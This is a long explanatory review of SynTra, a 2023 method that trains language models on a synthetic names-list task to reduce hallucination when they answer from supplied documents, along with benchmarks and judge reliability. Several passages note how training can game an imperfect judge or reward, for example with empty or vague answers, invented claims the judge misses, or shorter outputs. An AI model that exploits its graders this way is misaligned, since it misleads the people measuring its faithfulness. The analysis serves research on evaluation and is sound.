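# Training on synthetic tasks that provoke hallucination: does it reduce hallucination on real documents?

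## Grounding errors and why they are hard to train against

A large language model is a neural network that continues the text it receives, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hallucination is the usual name for the fluent inventions these models produce, such as a citation to an article nobody wrote or a product feature that does not exist. Models hallucinate when they answer from memory, and also when the user has pasted a document containing everything the answer needs into the prompt, as happens with meeting summaries, clinical notes and answers built from search results.

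*Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) proposed training a model on a synthetic task where it hallucinates often and a few lines of code can detect the hallucinations, in the hope that it would then hallucinate less on real documents too. This indirect approach is worthwhile only if training directly on real documents is impractical, which depends on what the error is and how hard it is to detect.

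### Grounding errors and factual errors

For example, in a short meeting transcript, Ana reports that the office lease ends in June, and Ben mentions a cheaper building on Harbour Street. Ana replies that they can decide whether to move once they have a second quote. A model then summarises the meeting as "The team noted that the lease ends in June and decided to move to Harbour Street," although nobody made that decision.

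The invented decision is a grounding error, a statement in the output that the context does not support. The context is the text in the prompt that the model is meant to answer from. Jones and colleagues use "hallucination" in this sense for document tasks, which are realistic jobs such as summarising a meeting or writing a clinical note from a supplied text. They also assume that the context always contains everything a correct answer needs, so a model that invents something cannot be filling a gap in the source.

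A factual error is a false statement about the world, whether or not the model was given a document. If a model is given only a question about the year of the first Moon landing and answers 1968, it has made a factual error but not a grounding error, because it had no context to depart from.

The decision to move was both false and ungrounded, but a statement can have one fault without the other. Suppose the summary added that the landlord raised rents across the city last year, which is true and which the model learned from news reports during training. This is still a grounding error, because nobody at the meeting mentioned it and a reader of the summary would assume that somebody had. Ana may also have misremembered the lease, which really ends in July. A summary that repeats "June" is then false but grounded. Checking for grounding errors therefore means comparing the output only with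 the context, even when the context is wrong.

### The hallucination rate

Let p be a prompt, made up of a context and a query, and let y be the model's output. Let h(p, y) equal 1 if y contains anything that the context does not support, and 0 otherwise. The hallucination rate on a task is the expected value of h:

H = E[h(p, y)]

The average runs over the prompts that make up the task and over the randomness with which the model picks its words. In practice one estimates it by counting. If 36 of 200 summaries contain at least one unsupported statement, the estimated rate is 18%. (The definition printed by Jones and colleagues has h equal to 1 when the output *is* supported, which would turn H into a rate of faithful answers. Their reported figures follow the convention given here, with lower numbers better.)

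Because h is scored per response, one ungrounded detail counts as much as ten, and longer outputs have more chances to fail. If each claim in a summary had an independent 1% chance of being ungrounded, a summary with five claims would fail about 5% of the time and one with forty claims about 33% of the time. This makes it hard to compare rates from tasks with different output lengths. A model can also get h to zero by always returning an empty page.

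### How often leading models make grounding errors

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 document tasks, in December 2024. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of four benchmarks, one of which is a revised version of FACTS Grounding. Human raters wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and each request comes with an instruction to answer from the document alone. The guidelines discouraged requests that require creativity, expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, so a low score is unlikely to reflect difficult subject matter.

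Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in the revised version, then check whether the prompt supports each response. A response fails if even one claim that needs support has none in the prompt. It also fails if it dodges the request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a detailed report. A reply that says only that wind energy is clean but has some challenges is grounded, but it fails because it is useless to the user.

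The table shows the percentage of responses that passed for some of the models tested, along with each model's accuracy on FACTS Parametric, a companion benchmark of factual questions that models answer from memory.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
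| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Even the best model here failed on about a quarter of the requests. Its hallucination rate, as judged, was at most that high, because some failures were evasive answers that invented nothing. Newer models did not reliably do better, and knowing more seemed to do little to keep a model's answers within the text it was given. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from memory but 5 points lower on grounding, a drop larger than the margins of error. o3 scored much higher than Claude 4.5 Opus from memory but 26 points lower on documents.

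The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that the top grounding score on Kaggle, which hosts the benchmark, had risen slightly to 76.17% by 25 March 2026, with GPT-5.2 in first place. Several stronger models have come out since, so the score is best read as an early-2026 figure.

The judges' mistakes affect these percentages. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses that people had rated. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 about a third, and that both failed a fair number of grounded ones.

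The other long-running measure is a leaderboard from Vectara, a company that works on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search step has fetched. The leaderboard dates from 2023 and by May 2025 ranked more than 160 models on how often they hallucinate in summaries, according to the company's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Vectara has since replaced the test with a harder one, meant to challenge models of the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation. Each model summarises articles from a private collection, and the company's own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores each summary. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

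This is closer to H as defined above than the FACTS score is, since it counts only unsupported content, but it relies on a single automatic detector. Vectara's researchers were dissatisfied with existing detectors, and in the same paper they introduce FaithJudge, a judge that is given hallucinations people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article. That works well for a leaderboard, where the articles stay fixed and people can annotate them in advance, but a training run constantly uses new documents that nobody has annotated.

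### Why training cannot simply count the errors

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each step needs a measure of how badly the model has just done. The hallucination rate would be the natural choice, but using it means evaluating h for every output the model produces during training.

A hand-written rule would take little compute, but it would have trouble detecting grounding errors. Jones and colleagues give the example of a summary that contains the invented term "fixed liability response". A program would have to identify this phrase as one that needs checking, then establish whether anything in the meeting corresponds to it. Matching words is not enough. If a speaker says "let's leave the vote until after the summer" and the summary puts the vote in the autumn, the statement is supported even though the word "autumn"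 never occurs in the transcript. Conversely, a program that looks for unfamiliar words would miss the invented move to Harbour Street, because "decide", "move" and "Harbour Street" all occur in what Ana and Ben said.

People can recognize paraphrases, but they are slow, and they too lose track of a long source while checking a summary against it. At ten minutes per transcript, 100,000 checks would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

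The remaining option is to use a judge, which has to read the whole context along with the output. Judging 100,000 outputs from 5,000-token transcripts means reading half a billion tokens, and methods that draw several answers per prompt multiply that number. In 2023 this was close to prohibitively expensive for most research groups. Running a capable model has become much cheaper since, so the argument from cost is weaker than when Jones and colleagues made it.

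The argument from judge error has held up better. A judge's verdict is a measurable stand-in for the behaviour one wants. A judge that misses a third of the errors may still rank models in roughly the right order on a leaderboard. But training with the same judge strengthens whatever earns a good verdict, including invented claims of the kind it tends to miss and answers too vague for it to mark as wrong. The judge's errors matter more as optimisation increases.

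Grounding errors are also hard to train against because gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can't learn directly from a yes-or-no verdict on a finished text. It works by calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and the verdict doesn't provide that information. A trainer therefore needs either a known correct output to imitate or a method that can learn from verdicts alone.

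### The training methods in outline

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. The models that Jones and colleagues used have 13 billion each. For each prompt, the trainer supplies a target output, computes the probability that the model assigns to it token by token, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. Training doesn't require judging the model's own outputs, but somebody has to know beforehand that the target is right.

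A learned postfix changes a model's instructions without changing its weights. Many models receive a system message, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful AI assistant", before the user's prompt. The model converts each token of this message into a vector, a list of numbers. Jones and colleagues, adapting an earlier technique called prefix-tuning, append a few vectors that don't correspond to any words and use gradient descent to adjust only those. The added vectors act like an extra instruction. They expected this to carry over to other tasks better than changes to the weights, because a system message holds high-level guidance.

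Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. To reduce grounding errors, the preferred answer would be faithful to the context and the rejected one would contain an invention. Write d for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. The loss on a pair is then

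−log σ(β(d_preferred − d_rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. All the checking happens when the trainer assembles the pairs, which makes a slow checker more bearable, though a mislabelled pair teaches the wrong lesson.

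Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a checker assigns each a reward. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If two answers out of eight are grounded and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each grounded answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO needs only verdicts, not example answers to imitate, but it uses verdicts faster than the other methods because every answer in every group needs one.

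Each of these methods depends on a person or program telling grounded output from ungrounded output, whether to choose targets, sort pairs or score answers. On meeting transcripts, this step is expensive and error-prone. Jones and colleagues therefore train on a synthetic task, an artificially generated one whose outputs a rule can check for grounding errors. They look for a task on which models also hallucinate often, so that there is plenty to correct. In their names retrieval task, the model has to pick certain names from a list, and any name in the output that is not on the list is a hallucination. The checker makes no mistakes and costs almost nothing to run. The trained model is then used on documents that can't be checked this exactly. This approach works only if inventing a name that is missing from a list and inventing a decision that is missing from a meeting share a cause that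 the training can affect.

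## How a synthetic task is designed to provoke and score invented content

Jones and colleagues require a synthetic task to make the model hallucinate often and to let a program detect the hallucinations with little computation. Summarising meetings often provokes hallucination, but no simple program can check which statements the transcript supports. Copying a single word is easy to check, but the model almost always gets it right, so training has little to correct.

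### The names retrieval task

Each prompt in the names retrieval task starts with a list of 100 made-up names. A program draws first and last names at random from the 50,000 most common in the United States, pairs them and prints one full name per line. It then picks a letter that starts at least one of the first names. The model has to give the first five people whose first names start with that letter, in the order they appear, or all of them if there are fewer than five. Because the program built the list, it can also work out the right answer. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 of these prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing.

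Because the pairing is random, the model can't answer from memory. Asking for five names probably also helps provoke inventions. A list of a hundred names has only four or five per letter on average, so lists often contain fewer than five matches, and a model that has found three may make up two more. Jones and colleagues did not test how much this matters.

To illustrate the scoring with a smaller version, suppose the list is Dora Whitfield, Karl Osei, Dennis Pruitt, Maya Lindqvist, Tom Harker, Dalia Reyes, Irene Volk and Dean Castillo, and the model has to give the first three people whose first names start with D.

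| Output | Exactly right? | Any name not on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Dora Whitfield, Dennis Pruitt, Dalia Reyes | Yes | No |
| Dora Whitfield, Dennis Pruitt | No | No |
| Dora Whitfield, Dennis Pruitt, Dalia Pruitt | No | Yes |

"Dalia" and "Pruitt" both occur on the list, just as "decide" and "Harbour Street" both occurred in the meeting transcript. A program can still detect the invented combination here because it only has to compare whole names.

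Jones and colleagues measured both columns for two models with 13 billion parameters, Vicuna 1.1 and Orca. Before training, both were exactly right less than 1% of the time and kept to names on the list less than 17% of the time, so their hallucination rate was above 83%, even though the system message told them to use "only the provided context". The task easily met the first requirement for these models.

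### The training loss and the hallucination rate

Instead of counting invented names, Jones and colleagues trained on the probability of the right answer, which gradient descent can use. If y* is the right answer to prompt p, the loss is

L = −log P(y* | p)

A synthetic task works best when only one answer is acceptable. If the only rule were to avoid names not on the list, any selection of up to five of the 100 names would pass, which allows about nine billion outputs. Jones and colleagues therefore added conditions, such as the order of the names and the commas between them, until only one output was acceptable.

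As a result, the loss also depends on errors unrelated to invention. Suppose the model produces only the three outputs in the table above, with the probabilities in the first row below. The other two rows show two ways these probabilities might change.

| | Correct | Incomplete | Invented name | Hallucination rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 1.61 |
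| Incomplete answers become correct | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 0.36 |
| Invented names disappear | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 1.61 |

In the second row, the loss falls sharply while the model invents names as often as before. In the third row, the model stops inventing names and the loss doesn't change.

Because the right answer is grounded, the hallucination rate on a prompt can't exceed 1 − P(y*), so pushing P(y*) towards 1 pushes hallucination towards zero. But much of the increase in P(y*) could come from getting better at finding matches, counting to five or using the right format. Jones and colleagues describe their method as optimising the true hallucination rate exactly, which overstates what it does. However, they found that invented names became rarer after training, even among answers that were not exactly right.

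They also point out that gradient-free methods could target invented names directly. A reward based only on avoiding invented names would give an empty answer full marks. The loss rules this out by requiring a complete answer, so its mismatch with the hallucination rate is partly useful.

### Failing without inventing

Before settling on names, Jones and colleagues tried two other tasks. One was to reverse the order of the words in a sentence. The other was to interleave two sentences by taking words from each in turn, so that "The lease ends" and "Ben found offices" become "The Ben lease found ends offices". The models did badly on both, and a program could check the answers perfectly. But the errors didn't look like hallucinations. When asked to interleave, for example, the models often wrote one sentence after the other, which adds nothing that wasn't in the prompt.

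This implies a third requirement, that the model must fail on the synthetic task in the same way as it fails on documents. Training a model to interleave sentences would presumably make it better at interleaving, but there is little reason to expect it to invent fewer decisions when it summarizes meetings. Jones and colleagues rejected the two tasks because the errors didn't match their intuitive idea of hallucination, and they report no results from training on either task. Those results would have been a useful control, because if a model trained to reverse sentences also hallucinated less on documents, the kind of failure would matter less than it seems to.

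Errors that look alike can have different causes. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), seven chat models counted the items in a list given in full. They often got the number wrong, and the pattern of wrong answers differed between models even on identical prompts. A wrong count is a grounding error by the definition used here, since the list doesn't support it, but it may have little in common with an invented name. So a resemblance between synthetic errors and document errors is only weak evidence that the same training will fix both.

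In the discussion section of their 2023 preprint, Jones and colleagues write that they "do not know what properties causally reduce hallucination". They think that what leads models to invent names likely overlaps with what leads them to invent content in summaries. This was still a hypothesis, supported mainly by the finding that training on names had some effect on hallucination in documents.

### Three errors a task can provoke

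Synthetic tasks can be sorted by the error they are meant to provoke. One is faulty copying, where the model has to reproduce something from the context and reproduces it wrongly. The names retrieval task is mainly of this kind, and so is sorting. Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, asked seven models to sort lists of up to 256 numbers or words, then used a program to count the items they had added or dropped. With each count expressed as a fraction of the original list's length, the score is

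Faithfulness = 1 − (added + dropped) / 2

A model scores 0.95 whether it drops ten items from a list of 100 or invents ten. Only the invented items are grounding errors, so a trainer who wants to reduce hallucination should count the two separately.

An exact scoring rule can also be too strict. When Herbold asked OpenAI's o3-mini to sort number words such as "three" alphabetically, the model often converted them to digits and sorted those. The scoring program counted each digit as an added item and each missing word as a dropped one. The model did not follow the instruction, but writing "3" in a summary of a text containing "three" would not mislead a reader. Training with this rule would discourage harmless paraphrase as well as invention.

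Another kind of task uses a counterfactual context, a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, the passage might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the model answers "Paris" when asked where the passage places the tower, it has used what it learned in training instead of the text. A program can check the answer by looking for one word. CANOE, a later method based on reinforcement learning, includes questions of this type.

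The conflict is harder to identify when the context is true. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 was asked to put a selection of US presidents in chronological order. It left out at least one name in 3 of 20 trials with lists of 15, and in more than half of trials with lists of 25 or 30. The paper suggests that obscure presidents are easier to lose, and that the model may have fallen back on the full list of presidents it had memorised. The omissions fit the first explanation better and are weak evidence for the second, because a model reciting the full list should add presidents who weren't in the selection.

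The remaining kind leaves the answer out of the context, so the only correct response is to abstain, which means stating that the answer is missing. The names retrieval task never does this, because at least one name always matches the letter. It comes close when only two names match and the model has to stop at two. Training on questions with no answer needs its own safeguards, since a model can learn to abstain too often.

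These errors can occur together. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes a test in which models had to copy a sequence of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. While copying "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro began to write what looks like part of a web address about sheriff's deputies in Orange County, California. Qwen3-8B, given "golden", began to write about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. Both models failed to copy the sequence and then wrote text that probably came from their training.

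### Whether current models still fail

A synthetic task is useful for training only while the model still gets it wrong. If a model is right 99% of the time, all eight answers in a GRPO group will be right on about 92% of prompts, and the model learns nothing from those prompts because the rewards are equal. The same problem arises when a task is too hard, since a model that is right 1% of the time will get all eight answers wrong on about 92% of prompts. The likelihood loss that Jones and colleagues used avoids the problem with hard tasks because it supplies the right answer, but a model that already assigns that answer a probability of 99% has little left to learn from it.

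Short retrieval tasks have reached that point. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the prompt contains eight pairs, such as a fruit and the word assigned to it, and the model has to give the word for one fruit. All four models tested were right at least 99% of the time, including Qwen3.5-9B, which is smaller than the models that Jones and colleagues trained. Longer prompts don't necessarily make retrieval harder. In *CoPE* (2026), every method compared scored almost perfectly at finding planted items in texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, although the methods differed considerably on realistic tasks.

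The closest recent equivalent to the names retrieval task is in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026). The model receives a list of random strings about 128,000 tokens long and has to find five in a row that contain particular letters. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% or 96% of the lists, depending on how much reasoning it did first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 91% or 93%. The three open models succeeded on 45% to 76%. A list of 100 names is much shorter, so a leading model of 2026 would probably make very few errors to learn from.

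Yet the best models of early 2026 failed about a quarter of the document requests in FACTS Grounding, so finding the right passage is evidently not enough. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models became less accurate on long inputs even when they could retrieve all the relevant evidence word for word. If a model retrieves names almost perfectly but still invents decisions in a meeting summary, the name retrieval task no longer provokes the error that needs fixing.

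One response is to make retrieval harder by adding decoys. In *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026), each item to retrieve is a long random identifier, and some of the labels differ from the right one by a single character. Longer prompts also require retrieving more identifiers, from 2 in the shortest to 16 in the longest. Jain and Velingker altered a quarter of the strings in their list so that each met one of the five conditions. When the models had to find every matching sequence, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 99% to 7% and GPT-5.4's from 93% to 5%.

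This task produces many failures, but most are the wrong kind for training a model not to invent content. Most often, the model ran out of output tokens while searching. When it gave a wrong answer, even the first word was wrong, which suggests that it had not found the sequence. This is closer to the rejected sentence tasks than to inventing a name. Decoys may even make invention less likely, since the model can pick a wrong answer that is in the context.

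Long copying tasks look more promising on this point. Herbold found no significant differences between models on lists of up to eight items, but on long lists all of them dropped some items and added others. In Chroma's copying test, most of the Gemini models' invented words began to appear at around 500 to 750 words. Both studies date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable, but it has published its test code.

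Long copying takes almost no compute to check, but much more to generate than names retrieval. An answer in the names retrieval task is at most five names long, whereas eight attempts at copying 5,000 words require the model to write about 40,000 words for a single prompt. This weakens one of the main reasons for using a synthetic task, which was that it needed little compute.

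## The names-list experiment and its results on real documents

Jones and colleagues trained Orca and Vicuna on the names retrieval task and then measured how often the models hallucinated on real documents. They call the method SynTra, short for "synthetic transfer". They released the paper as a preprint in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Their experiment seems to be the first direct test of whether training on a synthetic task reduces grounding errors elsewhere.

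Both models are based on Meta's first Llama model, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The prompt and output together could not exceed 2,048 tokens, or about three pages of text, so the real documents in the experiment are short.

### Ten trainable vectors

Jones and colleagues tried full fine-tuning and a learned postfix. The postfix gave the lower average hallucination rate on both models, and full fine-tuning sometimes made hallucination worse.

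The postfix consists of ten vectors of 5,120 numbers each, the same size as the system message's word vectors. Each starts as a copy of the vector for a space. After training on 100,000 examples, the vectors stay fixed and are added to prompts about meetings or patients.

This makes 10 × 5,120 = 51,200 trainable numbers, about one for every 250,000 weights in the model. Training them took one GPU, whereas full fine-tuning took four.

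Jones and colleagues call this prefix-tuning, but the term usually means a more powerful method. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors at every layer of the network, while prompt tuning adds them only at the input. SynTra does the latter, so "prompt tuning" is the more useful search term for readers who want to reproduce it.

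Jones and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 20 vectors and two learning rates (the size of each training step), and kept the settings that gave Orca the lowest hallucination rate on a separate set of search questions. They describe the names task as the only supervision, which is nearly right, but they also used real documents to choose these settings. They reused the settings for Vicuna because tuning it separately was too expensive.

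### The combined loss

A model trained only on lists of names might learn habits that suit lists of names, such as never starting a new line. Jones and colleagues call such features spurious attributes, because they go with correct answers on the synthetic task but have nothing to do with grounding. To discourage them, they added a second term to the loss:

L = α × L_syn + (1 − α) × L_ref

L_syn is the synthetic loss, the negative log-probability of the correct list of names. L_ref is the reference loss, which penalises the model for departing from its original outputs on ordinary prompts. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the original model would continue an answer with "June" 80% of the time and "July" 20%. The divergence is zero if the trained model gives the same probabilities, and about 0.1 if it gives 60%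 and 40%.

The reference data consisted of 50,000 questions about short passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. Half of these prompts also included an instruction to explain the reasoning or think step by step, which made the outputs more varied. Jones and colleagues combined the reference data with 50,000 names prompts and set α to 0.5, giving the two losses equal weight.

In the main text they write that they set α to 0 when training on synthetic data alone. This must be a slip, since α = 0 would remove the synthetic loss and leave only the reference loss. Their equation requires α = 1, the value they give in an appendix to the ICLR version.

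The reference questions are also document tasks, because the model answers them from a passage. If the original model invents something in its answer, the reference loss penalises the trained model for leaving it out. Half of the loss therefore discourages change on much the same kind of prompt where Jones and colleagues want it. They acknowledge this and take their results as evidence that it does no harm, but the results show only that some improvement survived. Jones and colleagues suggest that other values of α would change the balance between invented and correct details, but they tested only 1 and 0.5.

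### Hallucination rates before and after training

The trained models then did three document tasks:

- **Search answers.** The model answers a real query to the Bing search engine from ten retrieved passages. Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 queries from the MS MARCO dataset, all of which need more than a short factual answer.
- **Meeting questions.** The model answers a question about part of a meeting transcript. There are 852 questions, from the QMSum dataset. The model sees only the relevant part of the transcript, and only if that part is under 1,800 tokens.
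- **Clinical notes.** The model turns a conversation between a doctor and a patient into a note with four fixed sections. There are 207 conversations, which is the whole of the ACI-Bench dataset.

The original models received the same system message as the trained ones, including the instruction to use only the context, so any gain is in addition to what the instruction achieves alone. GPT-4 judged every output.

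The table gives the hallucination rates, in per cent, for the postfix trained with reference data. The last column divides each change by its standard error, which indicates how large a change to expect from chance alone.

| Model | Task | Before | After | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Search answers | 12.2 | 10.5 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| Orca | Meeting questions | 18.1 | 15.8 | −2.3 | 1.3 |
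| Orca | Clinical notes | 47.0 | 28.6 | −18.4 | 3.8 |
| Vicuna | Search answers | 26.2 | 24.6 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Vicuna | Meeting questions | 31.4 | 33.3 | +1.9 | 0.8 |
| Vicuna | Clinical notes | 50.2 | 42.3 | −7.9 | 1.6 |

Jones and colleagues print a margin beside each rate without defining it, but the margins match the standard errors one would expect from the number of documents. For Orca's clinical notes they are 3.5 before training and 3.3 after. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the change would be

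√(3.5² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.8

and 18.4 / 4.8 ≈ 3.8. A change that large would be very unlikely by chance, even allowing for the fact that it is the best of six. None of the other changes reaches two standard errors, the usual rough threshold. Five of the six rates fell, but if each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would fall about 11% of the time.

This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty in the small changes, because the samples are not independent. The models answered the same prompts before and after training, and prompts that were hard before tend to be hard afterward. Orca hallucinated on 17 fewer search answers out of 1,000 after training. That difference would exceed two standard errors if the verdict changed on only 70 prompts in total, but not if it changed on 200, which is roughly what independent samples would produce. Jones and colleagues don't report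 how many verdicts changed. The margins also leave out any variation between training runs, which could make the uncertainty larger.

On average across the three tasks, Orca's rate fell by 7.5 points and Vicuna's by 2.5. About four fifths of Orca's average gain comes from the clinical notes, which make up a tenth of the documents. If every document counted equally, the gain would be 3.6 points. For Vicuna, the other two tasks roughly cancel out, so the clinical notes account for the whole average gain. (In the text, Jones and colleagues put Orca's clinical gain at 16 points, but their table implies 18.4.)

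The gain may be concentrated there because the note must have sections for the patient's history, the physical examination, test results, and the assessment and plan. If the conversation doesn't mention any test results, a model may make some up to fill the section, much as it may make up names when a list has too few matches. Training on the names task could teach a model to stop when it runs out of material. Jones and colleagues don't break the errors down by section, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

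They also claim that SynTra can reduce hallucination for every model and every task. For Orca, the postfix lowered the hallucination rate on all three tasks. For Vicuna, the claim holds only if one chooses the training method separately for each task, because the postfix raised the rate on meeting questions and full fine-tuning slightly raised it on clinical notes. Choosing this way requires measuring hallucination on each real task first. That is feasible, since testing needs far fewer checks than training, but the extra step makes the method less automatic than the claim suggests.

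Jones and colleagues suggest that Orca gained more because they chose the settings using Orca, or because it was a better model to begin with and could make more use of an improved instruction. They did not test either explanation.

### How far the judge can be trusted

GPT-4 received each response along with its context and request. It listed any passages that the context didn't support, ignoring differences in wording, and gave the response a score from 0 to 10. Jones and colleagues counted every response that scored below 10 as a hallucination.

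The paper does not include the instructions GPT-4 was given to judge the outputs, describing them as proprietary and similar to those used to test grounding in production. Other researchers therefore can't run the same measurement on another model or check which errors GPT-4 tends to miss.

The measured hallucination rates evidently depended heavily on the wording of those instructions. Jones and colleagues first tried a published prompt that asked GPT-4 whether the context supported the response, contradicted it or gave too little information to tell. This produced rates of under 3%, which they considered far too low, although they report no human ratings of the true rate. They were probably right to reject the prompt. According to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), language models acting as judges tend to rate text as faithful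 by default, and the prompt strongly affects the range of scores they give. Still, a rate of 3% would mean about six faulty notes among the 207 clinical conversations, whereas the judge flagged around a hundred with the final prompt. The levels in the table are best read as rates under one particular, strict judge.

The before-and-after comparison is more reliable than the absolute levels because the same judge scored both, but its weak point is the cut-off. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), rewording a judge's prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point, though overall agreement with human raters stayed largely stable. A one-point change matters little for an average score, but under SynTra's rule a change from 10 to 9 reclassifies a faithful answer as a hallucination. Verdicts without a numerical cut-off can also depend on the prompt's wording. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?*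 (2026), two equivalent prompts led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, although those judges were choosing the better of two answers, not checking grounding.

Random misjudgements would tend to shrink the difference between the two rates, so they can't explain Orca's 18-point drop. The judge could still produce a false improvement if training changed the outputs in a way that it scores more leniently. Most obviously, the trained models may write shorter notes, which give the judge fewer claims to fault.

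### Whether the models simply wrote less

To test this, Jones and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft service for medical text to extract the entities in each clinical note, meaning specific terms such as drugs, symptoms, diagnoses and quantities. They then counted the entities that also appeared in the prompt (grounded) and those that did not (ungrounded). If a model only wrote less, both counts should fall by about the same percentage.

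The ICLR version also includes the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the average number of entities per note. The column "If only shorter" shows what the ungrounded count would have been if it had fallen by the same percentage as the grounded count.

| Model | Grounded before | Grounded after | Ungrounded before | Ungrounded after | If only shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
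| Orca | 17.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Vicuna | 17.6 | 15.0 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.8 | 20.4 | 16.2 | 12.7 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 22.6 | 14.0 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 8.7 |

After training, Orca's notes contained 1.4% fewer grounded entities and 19% fewer ungrounded ones, so writing less explains almost none of its improvement. The notes also kept their layout, with 88.4% containing at least one line break both before and after training.

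Vicuna's result is more mixed. It lost about a third of its ungrounded entities (32.3% in Jones and colleagues' table, 36.5% in their text) but also 14.8% of its grounded ones, so writing less could account for nearly half of the drop. The share of its notes with a line break fell from 83.1% to 57.0%, which suggests that some lost their section structure. Jones and colleagues write that SynTra "does not significantly reduce" grounded entities. This is fair for Orca, but a doctor might consider Vicuna's loss of one correct detail in seven significant.

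Which model improved more also depends on the measure. On clinical notes, Orca's judged hallucination rate fell by 39% and its count of ungrounded entities fell by 19%. Vicuna's rate fell by only 16%, but its count fell by about 32%. The two measures can differ because a model can remove many invented details without making many more notes completely free of hallucinations.

Many of the ungrounded entities are probably not hallucinations. After training, Orca's notes still contained an average of eight each, yet GPT-4 detected no problems in 71% of the notes. If a patient mentions high blood pressure and the note refers to hypertension, the term may not match anything in the conversation even though the statement is supported. The software also makes obvious mistakes, such as finding the entity "rib" inside the word "prescribe".

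The fall in ungrounded entities has another possible explanation. The names task rewards exact copying, so a model trained on it may stay closer to the wording of the conversation, writing "high blood pressure" where it would have written "hypertension". The count would then fall even if the model invented just as much. Jones and colleagues nonetheless treat the lower count as direct evidence that SynTra reduces hallucination. The judge, GPT-4, was instructed to ignore paraphrase and still found far fewer faulty notes from Orca, which supports their interpretation.

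Jones and colleagues also compared the models' outputs with reference answers written by people. One of the measures, ROUGE-1, reflects how many words the two texts share. On search answers, it rose from 29.4 to 33.9 for Orca and from 26.0 to 27.8 for Vicuna, and three related measures rose too. On meeting questions, ROUGE-1 changed by less than half a point for both models. The training therefore doesn't seem to have made the models worse at these tasks.

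The overlap is much weaker evidence about hallucination. When Jones and colleagues fully fine-tuned Orca with reference data, its outputs' overlap with the reference answers for search queries also increased, even as the judged hallucination rate rose from 12.2% to 19.6%. They also don't report overlap for the clinical notes, where the only clear improvement occurred.

### Llama 2 and later models

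Besides Orca and Vicuna, Jones and colleagues tested SynTra only on two Llama 2 models. They reused the settings chosen for Orca and, to save resources, did not run the GPT-4 evaluation, so there are no hallucination rates for either Llama 2 model. They describe the results as comparable to those for Orca and Vicuna.

That seems right for the 7B model. Its answers contained 21% fewer ungrounded entities and 6% fewer grounded ones, and their overlap with the reference answers rose slightly on both search answers and meeting questions.

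The 13B model, though larger and newer, did much worse and gave one of the weakest results in the experiment. Its ungrounded entities fell by half, the largest drop of the four models, but it also lost 38% of its grounded ones. Writing less would explain about three quarters of the drop in ungrounded entities. On meeting questions, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 30.7 to 26.7, which fits with the model leaving out relevant content. It might have done better with settings chosen for it.

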